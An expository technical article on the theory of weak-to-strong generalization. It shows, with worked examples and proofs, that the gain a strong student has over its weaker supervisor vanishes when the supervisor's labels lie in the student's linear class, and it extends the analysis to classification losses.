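# Realizable weak labels and why misfit-based weak-to-strong gains vanish

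## The setting: a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model, trained only on the outputs of a less capable model, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) named the phenomenon and proposed it as a small-scale analogy for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers now steer large models mainly by having people rate outputs and using training to reinforce the behavior they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but nobody can reliably check a million lines of intricate code. If a system learned its raters' mistakes along with their intentions, human ability would limit what it could be trained to do.

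In the experiment, a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, first learns a task from true labels. It then produces outputs, called weak labels, for inputs it was not trained on. Finally, a larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains only on those inputs and their weak labels.

Burns and colleagues also trained the strong model on true labels and took the resulting accuracy as a ceiling. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

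PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy).

PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing across 22 language-classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. On the ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered closer to a tenth.

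It is surprising that the student can outperform its supervisor, because the training objective rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. One family of explanations starts from the possibility that the student cannot match all of those labels. Making this precise requires a student simple enough to analyze.

### Frozen features and the linear class

A neural network converts an input *x* into a list of *d* numbers, its features, and a last layer combines these into a prediction. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, freeze the features that pretraining produced and let the student adjust only what comes after them. In the most common version that is a single linear layer. Write φ₁(*x*), …, φ_d(*x*) for the features. Every function the student can learn then has the form

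*s*(*x*) = θ₁φ₁(*x*) + … + θ_dφ_d(*x*),

and training amounts to choosing the weights θ. (One feature can be the constant 1, which takes care of an intercept.)

The set of all such functions is the strong class *S*. It is a linear space because adding two members gives another member whose weights are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a member by a number gives another member whose weights are multiplied by that number. "Linear" refers only to how the last layer combines the features, which can depend on the input in as complicated a way as the network allows.

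This is a real restriction, though people do train models this way. Burns and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with both models frozen, training only linear classification layers, and saw the same qualitative trends as with full finetuning, at lower accuracy. They also ran an image-recognition test in this style. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the student was a linear layer on frozen features from DINO, a family of vision models pretrained without labels. The larger DINO student reached 74.9% with true labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. It closed 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

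### Distance, projection, misfit and gain

Three functions matter from here on: the target *g*, which gives the true answers, the supervisor's labeling function *w*, and the student's learned function *s*. The theory compares them by average squared distance. For any two functions *a* and *b*,

‖*a* − *b*‖² = E[(*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))²],

where E is the average over inputs drawn from the task's distribution. The weak error is ‖*w* − *g*‖² and the student error is ‖*s* − *g*‖². The gain is the weak error minus the student error, so it is positive when the student beats its own supervisor. The misfit, ‖*s* − *w*‖², is the distance between the student and the labels that trained it. Anyone who holds the two models can estimate the misfit without a single true label, which is a good part of its appeal.

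Suppose the student has unlimited weak labels and picks the weights that minimize the average squared distance to them. It then learns the member of *S* closest to *w*, which is the projection of *w* onto *S*, written P*w*. The remainder, Q*w* = *w* − P*w*, is orthogonal to *S*, meaning that its product with any member of *S* averages to zero.

A task with only two inputs, equally likely, fits on a sheet of paper. A function is then a pair of values, hence a point on the sheet, and average squared distance is half the ordinary squared distance. Give the strong model one feature, equal to 1 on both inputs. The functions it can learn are those that assign both inputs the same value, and they form the diagonal line through the origin. Put the target at (2, 2), on the line. To find the student, drop a perpendicular from the supervisor's point to the diagonal. Here are two supervisors:

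| Weak labels | Weak error | Student | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 25 | (5, 5) | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| (7, 7) | 25 | (7, 7) | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The two supervisors have equal error. Most of the error in (9, 1) is a difference between the labels for the two inputs, which the student cannot express, so projection removes it. The labels (7, 7) already lie on the diagonal, so the misfit is zero and the student reproduces them exactly. The gain equals the misfit in both rows. This is an instance of a theorem by Charikar and colleagues, which states that the gain is at least the misfit when the target lies in *S*.

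Gain is measured in squared error and PGR in accuracy. Squared error is sensitive to any change in an output, but accuracy changes only when a prediction moves from one class to another, so a student can have a positive gain and a PGR of zero. Both are zero for a student that copies the supervisor exactly. A positive value of either measure does not mean that the student performs nearly as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

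### Two assumptions called realizability

In learning theory, a function is realizable when some member of the class under study reproduces it exactly. In the weak-to-strong setting, the word could apply to two functions, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Charikar and colleagues call the setting realizable when the target *g* lies in the student's class *S*. In a synthetic experiment, they ensured this by giving the strong model the same representation that generated the true answers. They explicitly state that the supervisor's function need not belong to *S*.

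When the target is realizable, the student can't do worse than its supervisor, because moving a point perpendicularly onto a line never takes it further from a truth on that line. Without realizability, projection can increase the error. If the target in the example were (1, 3) and the supervisor's labels were perfect, the student would still land on the diagonal, at (2, 2). Its error would be 1 and the supervisor's 0, so the gain would be −1. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe two cases with the same average weak error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when the large errors point out of *S*. Its error can exceed the supervisor's in the second case only because part of the target lies outside *S*.

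Early evidence suggests that real targets lie in *S* only in part. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear layers trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full finetuning. They concluded that the strong model's final features do not represent most of these tasks completely linearly.

Weak labels are realizable when the supervisor's function *w* lies in *S*, meaning that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the supervisor on every input, including its mistakes. This puts no condition on the target and doesn't require the labels to be accurate. For example, with the target at (1, 3) and a supervisor at (7, 7), the student still ends at (7, 7), and both have an error of 26.

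Burns and colleagues remark that, with infinite training data, naively fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. That is a fair expectation for a huge network with all its weights trainable. For a linear layer on frozen features, it holds only if *w* lies in *S*. Otherwise, the student converges to P*w* as the data grows, and more labels cannot remove the remaining misfit.

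### How weak labels come to lie in the strong class

An exact fit may sound like a mathematical curiosity. There are at least three ordinary ways to get one.

**Nested features.** Each of the supervisor's features may be a linear combination of the student's. If ψ(*x*) is the vector of weak features and φ(*x*) the vector of strong ones, then ψ(*x*) = Bφ(*x*) for some fixed matrix B. A supervisor with weights *v* computes *v*·ψ(*x*) = (Bᵀ*v*)·φ(*x*), a linear readout of the strong features with weights Bᵀ*v*. This holds for every *v*, so retraining the supervisor on other data changes its labels but keeps them in *S*. In the simplest case, the supervisor uses only the first few of the student's features, as in the synthetic tests by Burns and colleagues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies the limiting case where the two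 feature sets coincide, and supervisor and student share one linear class and one training rule.

Partial overlap between the supervisor's and student's features is presumably more common than nesting. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for the part of the supervisor's error that comes from the particular sample it was trained on. The student inherits this error in the directions that both feature sets span, but in directions that only the supervisor has, the error shrinks by a factor of *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of strong feature dimensions and *n* is the number of weak labels. This reduction doesn't occur when the supervisor's features are nested in the student's, because the supervisor then has no directions that the student lacks.

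The supervisor's labels may lie in the strong class *S* even if its features do not. Suppose the supervisor has two features, φ₁ + *r* and φ₂ − *r*, where the student can express φ₁ and φ₂ but not *r*. If the readout weights the features equally, *r* cancels and the labels lie in *S*. Otherwise, some of *r* remains. In this toy example the fit is a coincidence, and a slightly different training sample would break it.

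If a human rater's labeling function is in *S*, pretraining may be the reason. A model pretrained on large amounts of human writing may acquire features that predict what a person would say about a given input. If a linear layer can compute the rater's verdict from those features, the labeling function is in *S*, even if human judgment works very differently from the network. Burns and colleagues list this as one difference between their experiments and the eventual problem of humans supervising stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, whereas the students in the experiments were not pretrained to predict the errors of small language models. Copying the supervisor may therefore have been harder in the experiments than it will be when the supervisors are human.

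The student's input may contain the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues tested this by appending a sentence to every prompt that stated what the weak model thought the answer was. The student can then copy the supervisor's labels without learning how the supervisor works. If the student's features are frozen, this works only if the network carries the stated answer through to its final features in a form that a linear layer can pick out. A finetuned network can learn to do that. A rater's note left in a document under review would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

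### The question

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) expresses the intuition behind much of the theory, which is that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without incurring additional error. When the weak labels are realizable, some setting of the student's weights fits every mistake without additional error, and no other function fits the training labels better.

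A student that can copy its supervisor exactly may still learn a different function. When there are few weak labels, many functions may fit all of them, and the supervisor's is only one. A penalty on large weights or early stopping can also keep the student from fitting the labels exactly. There are therefore two questions to answer: what the student can gain when an exact copy of the supervisor is available to it, and whether the answer changes if training stops at some other function.

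## Population theorems for squared loss: why an exact fit leaves no gain

The simplest theorems about the gain assume that the student has unlimited weak labels. Statisticians call these population results because the averages run over the whole input distribution instead of a sample. The student therefore doesn't depend on which training inputs were drawn, and it equals the projection P*w*.

The central result is Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues. Suppose that *S* is convex, that the target *g* lies in *S*, and that the student *s* minimizes the average squared distance to *w* among all members of *S*. Then

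‖*s* − *g*‖² ≤ ‖*w* − *g*‖² − ‖*s* − *w*‖².

The student error is at most the weak error minus the misfit, so the gain is at least the misfit. A class is convex if it contains every function on the straight line between any two of its members. Linear spaces are convex, and so is the set of linear functions whose weights stay below a fixed size. The theorem puts no condition on the supervisor *w*, which can have any architecture and can have learned anything from its training data.

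### Proof by projection

Write ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = E[*a*(*x*)*b*(*x*)] for the average product of two functions, so that ‖*a*‖² = ⟨*a*, *a*⟩. The proof starts with some algebra that holds for any three functions. The supervisor's error *w* − *g* is the sum of *w* − *s* and *s* − *g*, and squaring and averaging this sum gives

‖*w* − *g*‖² = ‖*w* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *g*‖² + 2⟨*w* − *s*, *s* − *g*⟩.

Moving the student error to the left-hand side gives

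gain = misfit + 2⟨*w* − *s*, *s* − *g*⟩.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) derives the same decomposition for models that predict rewards, without assuming anything about the student's training. The assumptions of Theorem 1 are used only to show that the last term, the cross term, is not negative.

To see this, start at the student and move a fraction *t* of the way towards the target, to the function *h* = *s* + *t*(*g* − *s*), with *t* between 0 and 1. Both *s* and *g* lie in *S*, and *S* is convex, so *h* lies in *S* too. But *s* is the closest member of *S* to the weak labels, so *h* can't be closer:

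‖*w* − *s*‖² − 2*t*⟨*w* − *s*, *g* − *s*⟩ + *t*²‖*g* − *s*‖² ≥ ‖*w* − *s*‖².

Cancel ‖*w* − *s*‖² from both sides and divide by *t*. This leaves

2⟨*w* − *s*, *g* − *s*⟩ ≤ *t*‖*g* − *s*‖².

The right-hand side tends to zero as *t* shrinks, so ⟨*w* − *s*, *g* − *s*⟩ cannot be positive. The cross term ⟨*w* − *s*, *s* − *g*⟩ therefore cannot be negative, which proves the theorem. Intuitively, if a small step towards the target brought the student closer to the weak labels, *s* would not be the best fit to them.

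When *S* is a linear space, the inequality becomes an equality. The whole line through *s* and *g* then lies in *S*, so the same argument works for negative *t*, and ⟨*w* − *s*, *g* − *s*⟩ cannot be negative either. The cross term is therefore zero and the gain equals the misfit. This agrees with the synthetic experiments of Charikar and colleagues, who trained linear layers and found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

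The gain can exceed the misfit if the student's class is bounded. In the earlier task with two equally likely inputs, the student's functions form a diagonal line and the target is (2, 2). Suppose a limit on the weights confines the student to the part of the diagonal between (0, 0) and (3, 3). With a supervisor at (9, 1), an unrestricted student would end at (5, 5), but the restricted one ends at (3, 3). The weak error is 25, the student error is 1 and the misfit is 20, so the gain of 24 is larger than the misfit. The limit also changes the result for the supervisor at (7, 7), whose labels the unrestricted student copied exactly. Those labels now lie outside the class, so the student again ends at (3, 3) and the gain rises from 0 to 24. Whether weak labels are realizable therefore depends on every restriction on the student's weights as well as on its features.

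Convexity matters because without it the best fit to the weak labels can be farther from the target than the labels are. Suppose the student can choose only between (2, 2) and (7, 7), the target is (2, 2), and the supervisor's labels are (5, 5). The labels are closer to (7, 7), so the student picks that, and its error is 25 while the supervisor's is 9. The gain is −16, even though the student could have chosen the target and the misfit is 4.

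### When the student can copy the supervisor

Suppose that *w* lies in *S*. The distance from *w* to itself is zero, so the projection of *w* is *w*. Training therefore returns *s* = *w*, and the misfit is zero. Lang and colleagues similarly note that a classifier that makes no errors on the weak labels exactly minimizes the training objective. If some of the student's features are redundant, several weight settings may give zero misfit, but they all compute the same function, except perhaps on inputs with probability zero.

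When the misfit is zero, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the gain is at least zero. This lower bound is compatible with a gain of any size, so the theorem does not imply that zero misfit means zero gain. For the restricted student above, the gain exceeded the misfit by 4 with one supervisor and by 8 with the other.

It is true for a simpler reason. Since *s* = *w*,

‖*s* − *g*‖² = ‖*w* − *g*‖²,

and the gain is exactly zero. This argument does not use convexity, and it does not require the target to lie in *S*. In the class that contains only (2, 2) and (7, 7), a student with a supervisor at (7, 7) picks (7, 7) and gains nothing. It doesn't depend on measuring success by squared error either. Two functions that agree on every input have the same accuracy, rank the inputs in the same order and make the same mistakes. (The inequality itself does need separate treatment for other losses, and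 *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves a version for multi-class classifiers.)

The argument holds only if training reaches the minimum over the whole input distribution and the test inputs come from that same distribution. Suppose two of the student's features are always equal on the training inputs. The student can then put its weight on either one and match the supervisor perfectly. If the features differ on new kinds of inputs, the student and supervisor may differ too, and the training objective does not determine which will be more accurate there.

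Charikar and colleagues interpret the misfit as the erroneous knowledge that the strong model does not obtain from the weak one. On this reading, a student with zero misfit has obtained all of the weak model's erroneous knowledge. They also raise the "perhaps counterintuitive" question of how to find weak models that the strong model fits badly. With realizable weak labels, the opposite extreme, the student can fit the supervisor exactly and so learns nothing that the supervisor didn't already have.

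### Three supervisors with the same error

A small example shows how much depends on where the supervisor's error lies. Suppose the task is to grade handwritten essays. Let *z*₁ measure the strength of an essay's argument, *z*₂ its grammar, and *v* the neatness of its handwriting. Scale each to have mean zero and variance 1, and assume that the three are uncorrelated. The true grade, relative to the average, is

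*g* = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂.

The strong model reads a typed transcript, so its features include *z*₁ and *z*₂ but no information about the handwriting. *S* therefore consists of all linear combinations of *z*₁ and *z*₂. Because *z*₁, *z*₂ and *v* are uncorrelated with unit variance, the average square of *az*₁ + *bz*₂ + *cv* is *a*² + *b*² + *c*², and projecting onto *S* deletes the *v* term.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's mistake | Weak error | Student | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
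|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*z*₁ | −*z*₂ | 1 | 2*z*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *g* + *v* | *v* | 1 | *g* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *g* + 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*v* | 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*v* | 1 | *g* + 0.6*z*₁ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three supervisors have a weak error of 1. The supervisor that produces *g* + *v* grades argument and grammar correctly but also rewards neat handwriting. The student has no access to the handwriting, so its best fit to these labels is the true grade, which removes the whole error. The supervisor that produces *g* + 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*v* rewards handwriting and also gives too much credit for argument. The student removes the handwriting error but still gives too much credit for argument.

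The supervisor that produces 2*z*₁ ignores grammar. The student has a grammar feature and would have reached zero error if trained on true grades. But the supervisor's labels give grammar no weight, so the best fit to them gives it no weight either. The same labels would be correct for a task in which only the argument counted, and nothing in them distinguishes that task from the real one.

The grader that ignores grammar may be well trained. If its only feature is *z*₁, then 2*z*₁ is the best function it can learn, even from unlimited true grades. This is the case of nested features, where the strong model has all of the weak model's features and more. In a population regression with no penalty on the weights, the extra features bring no gain.

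If the supervisor's mistake is cos(θ)*z*₁ + sin(θ)*v*, the weak error is 1 at every angle θ, but the gain is sin²(θ), which can take any value from 0 to 1.

Let *e* = *w* − *g* be the supervisor's mistake as a function of the input, and split it into P*e*, the part inside *S*, and Q*e*, the remainder. Li and Cai call ‖P*e*‖² the transmitted error and ‖Q*e*‖² the filtered error, and the two sum to the weak error. When the target lies in *S*, the student error is the transmitted error and the gain is the filtered error. The target then contributes nothing to Q*w*, so whatever part of the weak labels the student fails to fit is error. Charikar and colleagues likewise write that any misfit is only ever "in the correct direction". They contrast this with classification, where the kind of disagreement between student and supervisor may matter as well as the amount.

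Li and Cai's theorems cover a student trained on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels, with weights that sum to 1. If every supervisor's function lies in *S*, so does every such average, and no choice of weights produces a student that beats the average it trained on. Charikar and colleagues had suggested that an ensemble of weak models might give a gain close to the sum of their individual misfits, which is zero when every misfit is zero.

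The student may still beat each individual supervisor. Suppose one grader produces *g* + *z*₁ and another *g* − *z*₁. Each has an error of 1, but their average is exactly *g*, so a student trained on the average has an error of zero. This improvement comes from the averaging, and averaging the two graders' outputs without training a student would achieve the same result. Li and Cai therefore separate three questions, since a positive answer to one does not settle the others: whether the student beats the average it trained on, whether it beats the best single supervisor, and whether it matches a student trained on true labels.

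### When the target lies outside the strong class

Suppose now that the target has a part Q*g* that no member of *S* can express. The student is still P*w*, because training does not involve the target. The supervisor's mistake splits into P*w* − P*g*, which lies inside *S*, and Q*w* − Q*g*, which is orthogonal to *S*. By Pythagoras,

weak error = ‖P*w* − P*g*‖² + ‖Q*w* − Q*g*‖².

The student has nothing outside *S*, so it misses all of Q*g*:

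student error = ‖P*w* − P*g*‖² + ‖Q*g*‖².

Subtracting removes the part inside *S*, which student and supervisor share. What remains is ‖Q*w* − Q*g*‖² − ‖Q*g*‖², and multiplying out the first square gives

gain = ‖Q*w*‖² − 2⟨Q*w*, Q*g*⟩ = misfit − 2⟨Q*w*, Q*g*⟩.

If *w* lies in *S*, then Q*w* = 0, so both terms vanish and the gain is zero for every target, which agrees with the direct argument. If *w* lies outside *S*, the extra term can have either sign. It reduces the gain when the part of the labels that the student discards is positively correlated with the part of the target that the student cannot express, because the student is then discarding correct information about the target.

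Suppose the true grade in the grading example does reward neat handwriting, so *g* = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *v*. Let the supervisor grade argument and grammar correctly but give handwriting a weight of *c*, so *w* = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *cv*. For any *c*, the student learns 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ and has an error of 1. The weak error is (*c* − 1)², the misfit is *c*² and the gain is *c*² − 2*c*.

| Supervisor's weight on handwriting, *c* | Weak error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
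|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

At *c* = 1 the supervisor is perfect, so the student's error equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues saw this pattern when they swapped the roles of their models so that the supervisor had the better features. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. At *c* = −1 the supervisor penalizes neat handwriting, and the misfit is again 1, but the gain is 3.

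The student always gives handwriting a weight of zero. It beats the supervisor when zero is closer to the correct weight than *c* is, which happens when *c* is negative or greater than 2. At *c* = 2 the supervisor overshoots by as much as the student undershoots, so the gain is zero even though the misfit is 4. Zero misfit guarantees zero gain, but the gain can also be zero when the misfit is not.

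Li and Cai write the same identity in terms of the supervisor's mistake. Let *A* = ‖Q*g*‖² be the error of a student trained on unlimited true labels, which no student in *S* can improve on. Then

student error = *A* + ‖P*e*‖² and gain = ‖Q*e*‖² − *A*.

Training a student replaces the filtered error by *A*, which helps when the supervisor's mistakes outside *S* are larger than the part of the target that the student loses. These formulas require the student to be an exact projection. A penalty on the weights or early stopping adds a term, and Li and Cai prove that this term vanishes for all targets and all supervisors only if the learning rule is a projection.

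They then show that the supervisor's accuracy alone is not enough to predict the gain. For a fixed weak error and a fixed *A*, the student error can lie anywhere between *A* and *A* plus the weak error, and every value in that range occurs for some arrangement of the supervisor's mistakes, provided that there are enough dimensions both inside and outside *S*. With a weak error of 5 and *A* = 2, the student error can be anything from 2 to 7, so the gain can be anything from 3 down to −2. (The two cases in the previous section with student errors of 3 and 6 both have this weak error and this *A*.) With several supervisors, knowing how strongly their mistakes are correlated with each other does not narrow the range for any fixed average of them, because those correlations do not determine which mistakes the student can express.

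Realizable weak labels correspond to a single point in this range. If *w* lies in *S*, the part of the mistake *e* = *w* − *g* outside *S* is exactly −Q*g*, so the supervisor misses the same part of the target that the student must miss. The filtered error therefore equals *A*, and the student error equals the weak error.

This case differs from the one at the bottom of the range, where the mistake *e* lies entirely in *S* and the gain is −*A*. When the mistake lies in *S* but the target doesn't, the labels *w* = *g* + *e* lie outside *S*. The supervisor then has the inexpressible part of the target right, and the student loses it. The conditions "the labels lie in *S*" and "the mistake lies in *S*" are equivalent only when the target is realizable.

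Li and Cai's main practical conclusion is that a developer should not choose supervisors by accuracy, because a very accurate supervisor may make exactly the mistakes that the student inherits. This warning does not apply when all the candidates' labels are realizable, because each student then copies its supervisor, and the most accurate supervisor produces the most accurate student. Charikar and colleagues suggest instead choosing the student with the smallest difference between weak error and misfit. When every misfit is zero, this rule also selects the student of the most accurate supervisor.

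### Knowing the gain without knowing the target

Unlabeled inputs are enough to measure the misfit but not, in general, the gain, because the term ⟨Q*w*, Q*g*⟩ involves the target.

Li and Cai give an example in which this difficulty matters. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent quantities that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the student's class contain the combinations of *u* and *z*. One supervisor in their example produces 2*u* + *z* + *v*, from which the student learns 2*u* + *z*, so the misfit is 1. If the target is ½*u* + *v*, the weak error is 3.25, the student error is 4.25 and the gain is −1. If the target is −½*u* − *v*, the weak error is 11.25, the student error is 8.25 and the gain is 3. The inputs, the weak labels and the student are identical in the two cases. A procedure that sees no true labels must therefore give the same answer in both, however much unlabeled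 data it has, and if it guesses at random, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Some outside knowledge about the target narrows this down. Suppose we know that the inexpressible part of the target is no larger than some number ρ, in the sense that ‖Q*g*‖ ≤ ρ. The cross term is then at most ρ times the square root of the misfit, so the gain lies between

misfit − 2ρ√misfit and misfit + 2ρ√misfit.

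Li and Cai prove that this interval is sharp, meaning that every value in it comes from some target consistent with the bound. In the example above, the misfit is 1 and ρ = 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, and the two targets produce its endpoints. The interval guarantees a positive gain only when the misfit is greater than 4ρ². The value of ρ must come from a source other than the weak labels and the models.

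The interval reduces to a single point in two cases. If ρ = 0, the target lies in *S* and the gain equals the misfit, but checking this assumption requires true labels. If the misfit is zero, the gain is zero for every value of ρ, so no assumption about the target is needed. A developer who finds that the student reproduces its supervisor everywhere can therefore conclude, without true labels, that training the student brought no improvement on this distribution.

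The developer still doesn't know how accurate either model is, because two identical models with zero misfit may both be perfect or both be badly wrong. If the supervisor is perfect and realizable, zero gain is the best possible outcome.

### Nearly realizable labels

Exact copies are an idealization, so it is worth asking what a small but positive misfit implies. Part of the answer comes from the triangle inequality, which Charikar and colleagues prove for root-mean-square distances on the way to their second theorem. The distance from *s* to *g* cannot exceed the distance from *s* to *w* plus the distance from *w* to *g*, and the same holds with *s* and *w* exchanged. Therefore

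|√(student error) − √(weak error)| ≤ √misfit.

A student that closely matches its supervisor's predictions has an error close to its supervisor's. If the weak error is 1 and the misfit is 0.01, the square root of the student error is between 0.9 and 1.1. The student error is therefore between 0.81 and 1.21, and the gain is between −0.21 and 0.19. These bounds hold for any student and any target, whether or not training found a projection.

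Because of the square roots, a misfit of 0.01 permits a gain of up to 0.19 when the weak error is 1. With a linear class, a gain this large requires a target that lies partly outside *S*, because a realizable target makes the gain exactly 0.01. The gain can also be negative. For the supervisor with *c* = 0.1 in the handwriting table, the labels contain a tenth of the correct credit for handwriting, the student discards it, and the gain is −0.19. At *c* = −0.1, the labels contain a slight penalty for neat handwriting. The misfit is still 0.01, but the student now removes something harmful, and the error falls from 1.21 to 1, a gain of 0.21. As *c* goes to zero, the gain shrinks in proportion to *c*, while the misfit shrinks in proportion to *c*². So when the target is not realizable, a small misfit correctly indicates that the gain is small, but it can be misleading about the gain's order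 of magnitude and sign.

### The slack in Theorem 2

Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers unrealizable targets and a finite number of weak labels at once. Let ε be the squared distance from the target to the closest member of *S*. (For a linear class, this is the quantity *A* above.) The student minimizes the squared error on *n* weak labels drawn at random, and all the functions involved are bounded. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

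student error ≤ weak error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((*C*/*n*)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/*n*)^¼),

where *C* measures the complexity of the strong class and O(…) stands for a term at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The added terms are the slack. They vanish as the strong model's features improve and the number of labels grows, which leaves Theorem 1.

A bound of this kind is useful only if the misfit is larger than the slack. If the slack is larger, the right-hand side exceeds the weak error, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the student is worse than its supervisor. When the weak labels are nearly realizable, the misfit is small, so the slack is likely to exceed it.

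The proof makes it possible to put numbers on the first slack term. With unlimited labels, the slack due to the target is

2ε + 2√(ε × weak error) + 2√(ε × ‖*s* − P*g*‖²).

Suppose the target is *g* = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 0.1*v*, in which handwriting counts for very little, and the supervisor is *w* = 2*z*₁, which omits both grammar and handwriting. The inexpressible part of the target gives ε = 0.01, the weak error is 1.01, and ‖*s* − P*g*‖² = 1. The slack is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.20, or about 0.42, which is roughly forty times ε. Because the weak labels are realizable, the student is identical to the supervisor and also has an error of 1.01, while the theorem's upper bound is 1.43.

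Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Charikar and colleagues apply the triangle inequality several times, which works for any convex class but adds a square-root term each time. For a linear class, Li and Cai's interval is tighter. With ρ² = 0.01, it guarantees a positive gain for any misfit above 0.04, while the explicit slack, with a weak error of 1, exceeds 0.2 even without its last term.

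The terms that depend on *n* shrink slowly. Reducing (1/*n*)^¼ from 0.1 to 0.01 means going from ten thousand labels to a hundred million, a ten-thousandfold increase. The fourth root comes from taking two square roots. A general sampling argument shows that the squared distance between the student fitted to *n* labels and the ideal student falls like 1/√*n*. The triangle inequality applies to plain distances rather than squared ones, so using it requires another square root. The theorem doesn't specify the constants multiplying these terms, so it can't be used to calculate how many labels would suffice in a given case.

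Charikar and colleagues found slack in their own data. On ESOL, a dataset of molecular properties, the weak error minus the misfit averaged −0.89 for one supervisor. A squared error cannot be negative, and the student's was 1.39, so the slack must have been at least 2.28. They conclude that the error terms are "non-negligible".

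## Classification theorems: soft labels, hard labels and other losses

Most of the tasks that Burns and colleagues studied were classification tasks, and developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy instead of squared error. A student that can express its weak labels still gains nothing if the loss on each input is smallest only when the student's output equals the label. Copying the supervisor *w* then minimizes the loss on every input. Any function that differs from *w* on a set of inputs with positive probability has a larger average loss, so training to the population minimum returns *w*.

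Take a logistic student, which outputs a probability for one of two classes:

*s*(*x*) = σ(θ₁φ₁(*x*) + … + θ_dφ_d(*x*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The sum inside σ is the student's log-odds. If the supervisor passes on its own probability *w*(*x*), known as a soft label, the cross-entropy on that input is −*w* ln *s* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *s*). For a label of 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.526 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.500 for 0.8 and 0.545 for 0.9. The minimum is the entropy of the label, which is above zero because the label is uncertain. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(*w*‖*s*), which is zero only when the two probabilities match. The misfit of a classifier is therefore an average KL divergence.

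Soft labels are realizable for this student when the supervisor's log-odds are a linear function of the strong features. This is always true if the supervisor is also logistic and its features are nested in the student's.

### Bregman divergences and the misfit bound

Squared error and KL divergence belong to one family. Draw a strictly convex curve ψ, meaning one that bends upward everywhere, and its tangent at a point *b*. The Bregman divergence from *a* to *b* is the height of the curve above that tangent at *a*:

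D(*a*, *b*) = ψ(*a*) − ψ(*b*) − ψ′(*b*)(*a* − *b*).

The curve ψ(*a*) = *a*² gives the Bregman divergence (*a* − *b*)², and ψ(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) gives the KL divergence between two probabilities. A Bregman divergence is never negative and is zero only when *a* = *b*. Unlike a distance, it can depend on the order of its arguments. For example, KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37, but KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51.

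Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* covers the whole family. It assumes that the target *g* lies in *S*, that *S* is convex and that the student minimizes the average of D(*s*, *w*). (It also needs a mild technical condition, which squared error and KL divergence both meet.) Then, on average over inputs,

D(*g*, *s*) ≤ D(*g*, *w*) − D(*s*, *w*).

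The proof follows the one for squared loss. For any three functions, D(*g*, *w*) equals D(*g*, *s*) + D(*s*, *w*) plus a cross term, which is now (*g* − *s*)(ψ′(*s*) − ψ′(*w*)). Convexity makes the average of this term nonnegative. For classification, the theorem implies that the student's cross-entropy on the true labels is at least KL(*s*‖*w*) lower than the supervisor's.

As with squared loss, zero misfit means *s* = *w*, so the two losses are equal. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that if the supervisor's function lies in the class, the student will be that function.

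The convexity condition is harder to satisfy than for squared loss, because *S* now contains probabilities instead of linear scores. Averaging two logistic curves doesn't generally give another logistic curve. If one curve rises steeply at *x* = −1 and the other at *x* = 1, their average has a plateau at one half between the two rises, and no single logistic curve has that shape. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the ordinary logistic student.

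Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to let the student output a weighted average of *k* logistic predictions, with weights that are positive and sum to 1. If the target lies in the original class and regularization keeps the predictions from getting too close to 0 or 1, then

gain ≥ misfit − O(1/√*k*).

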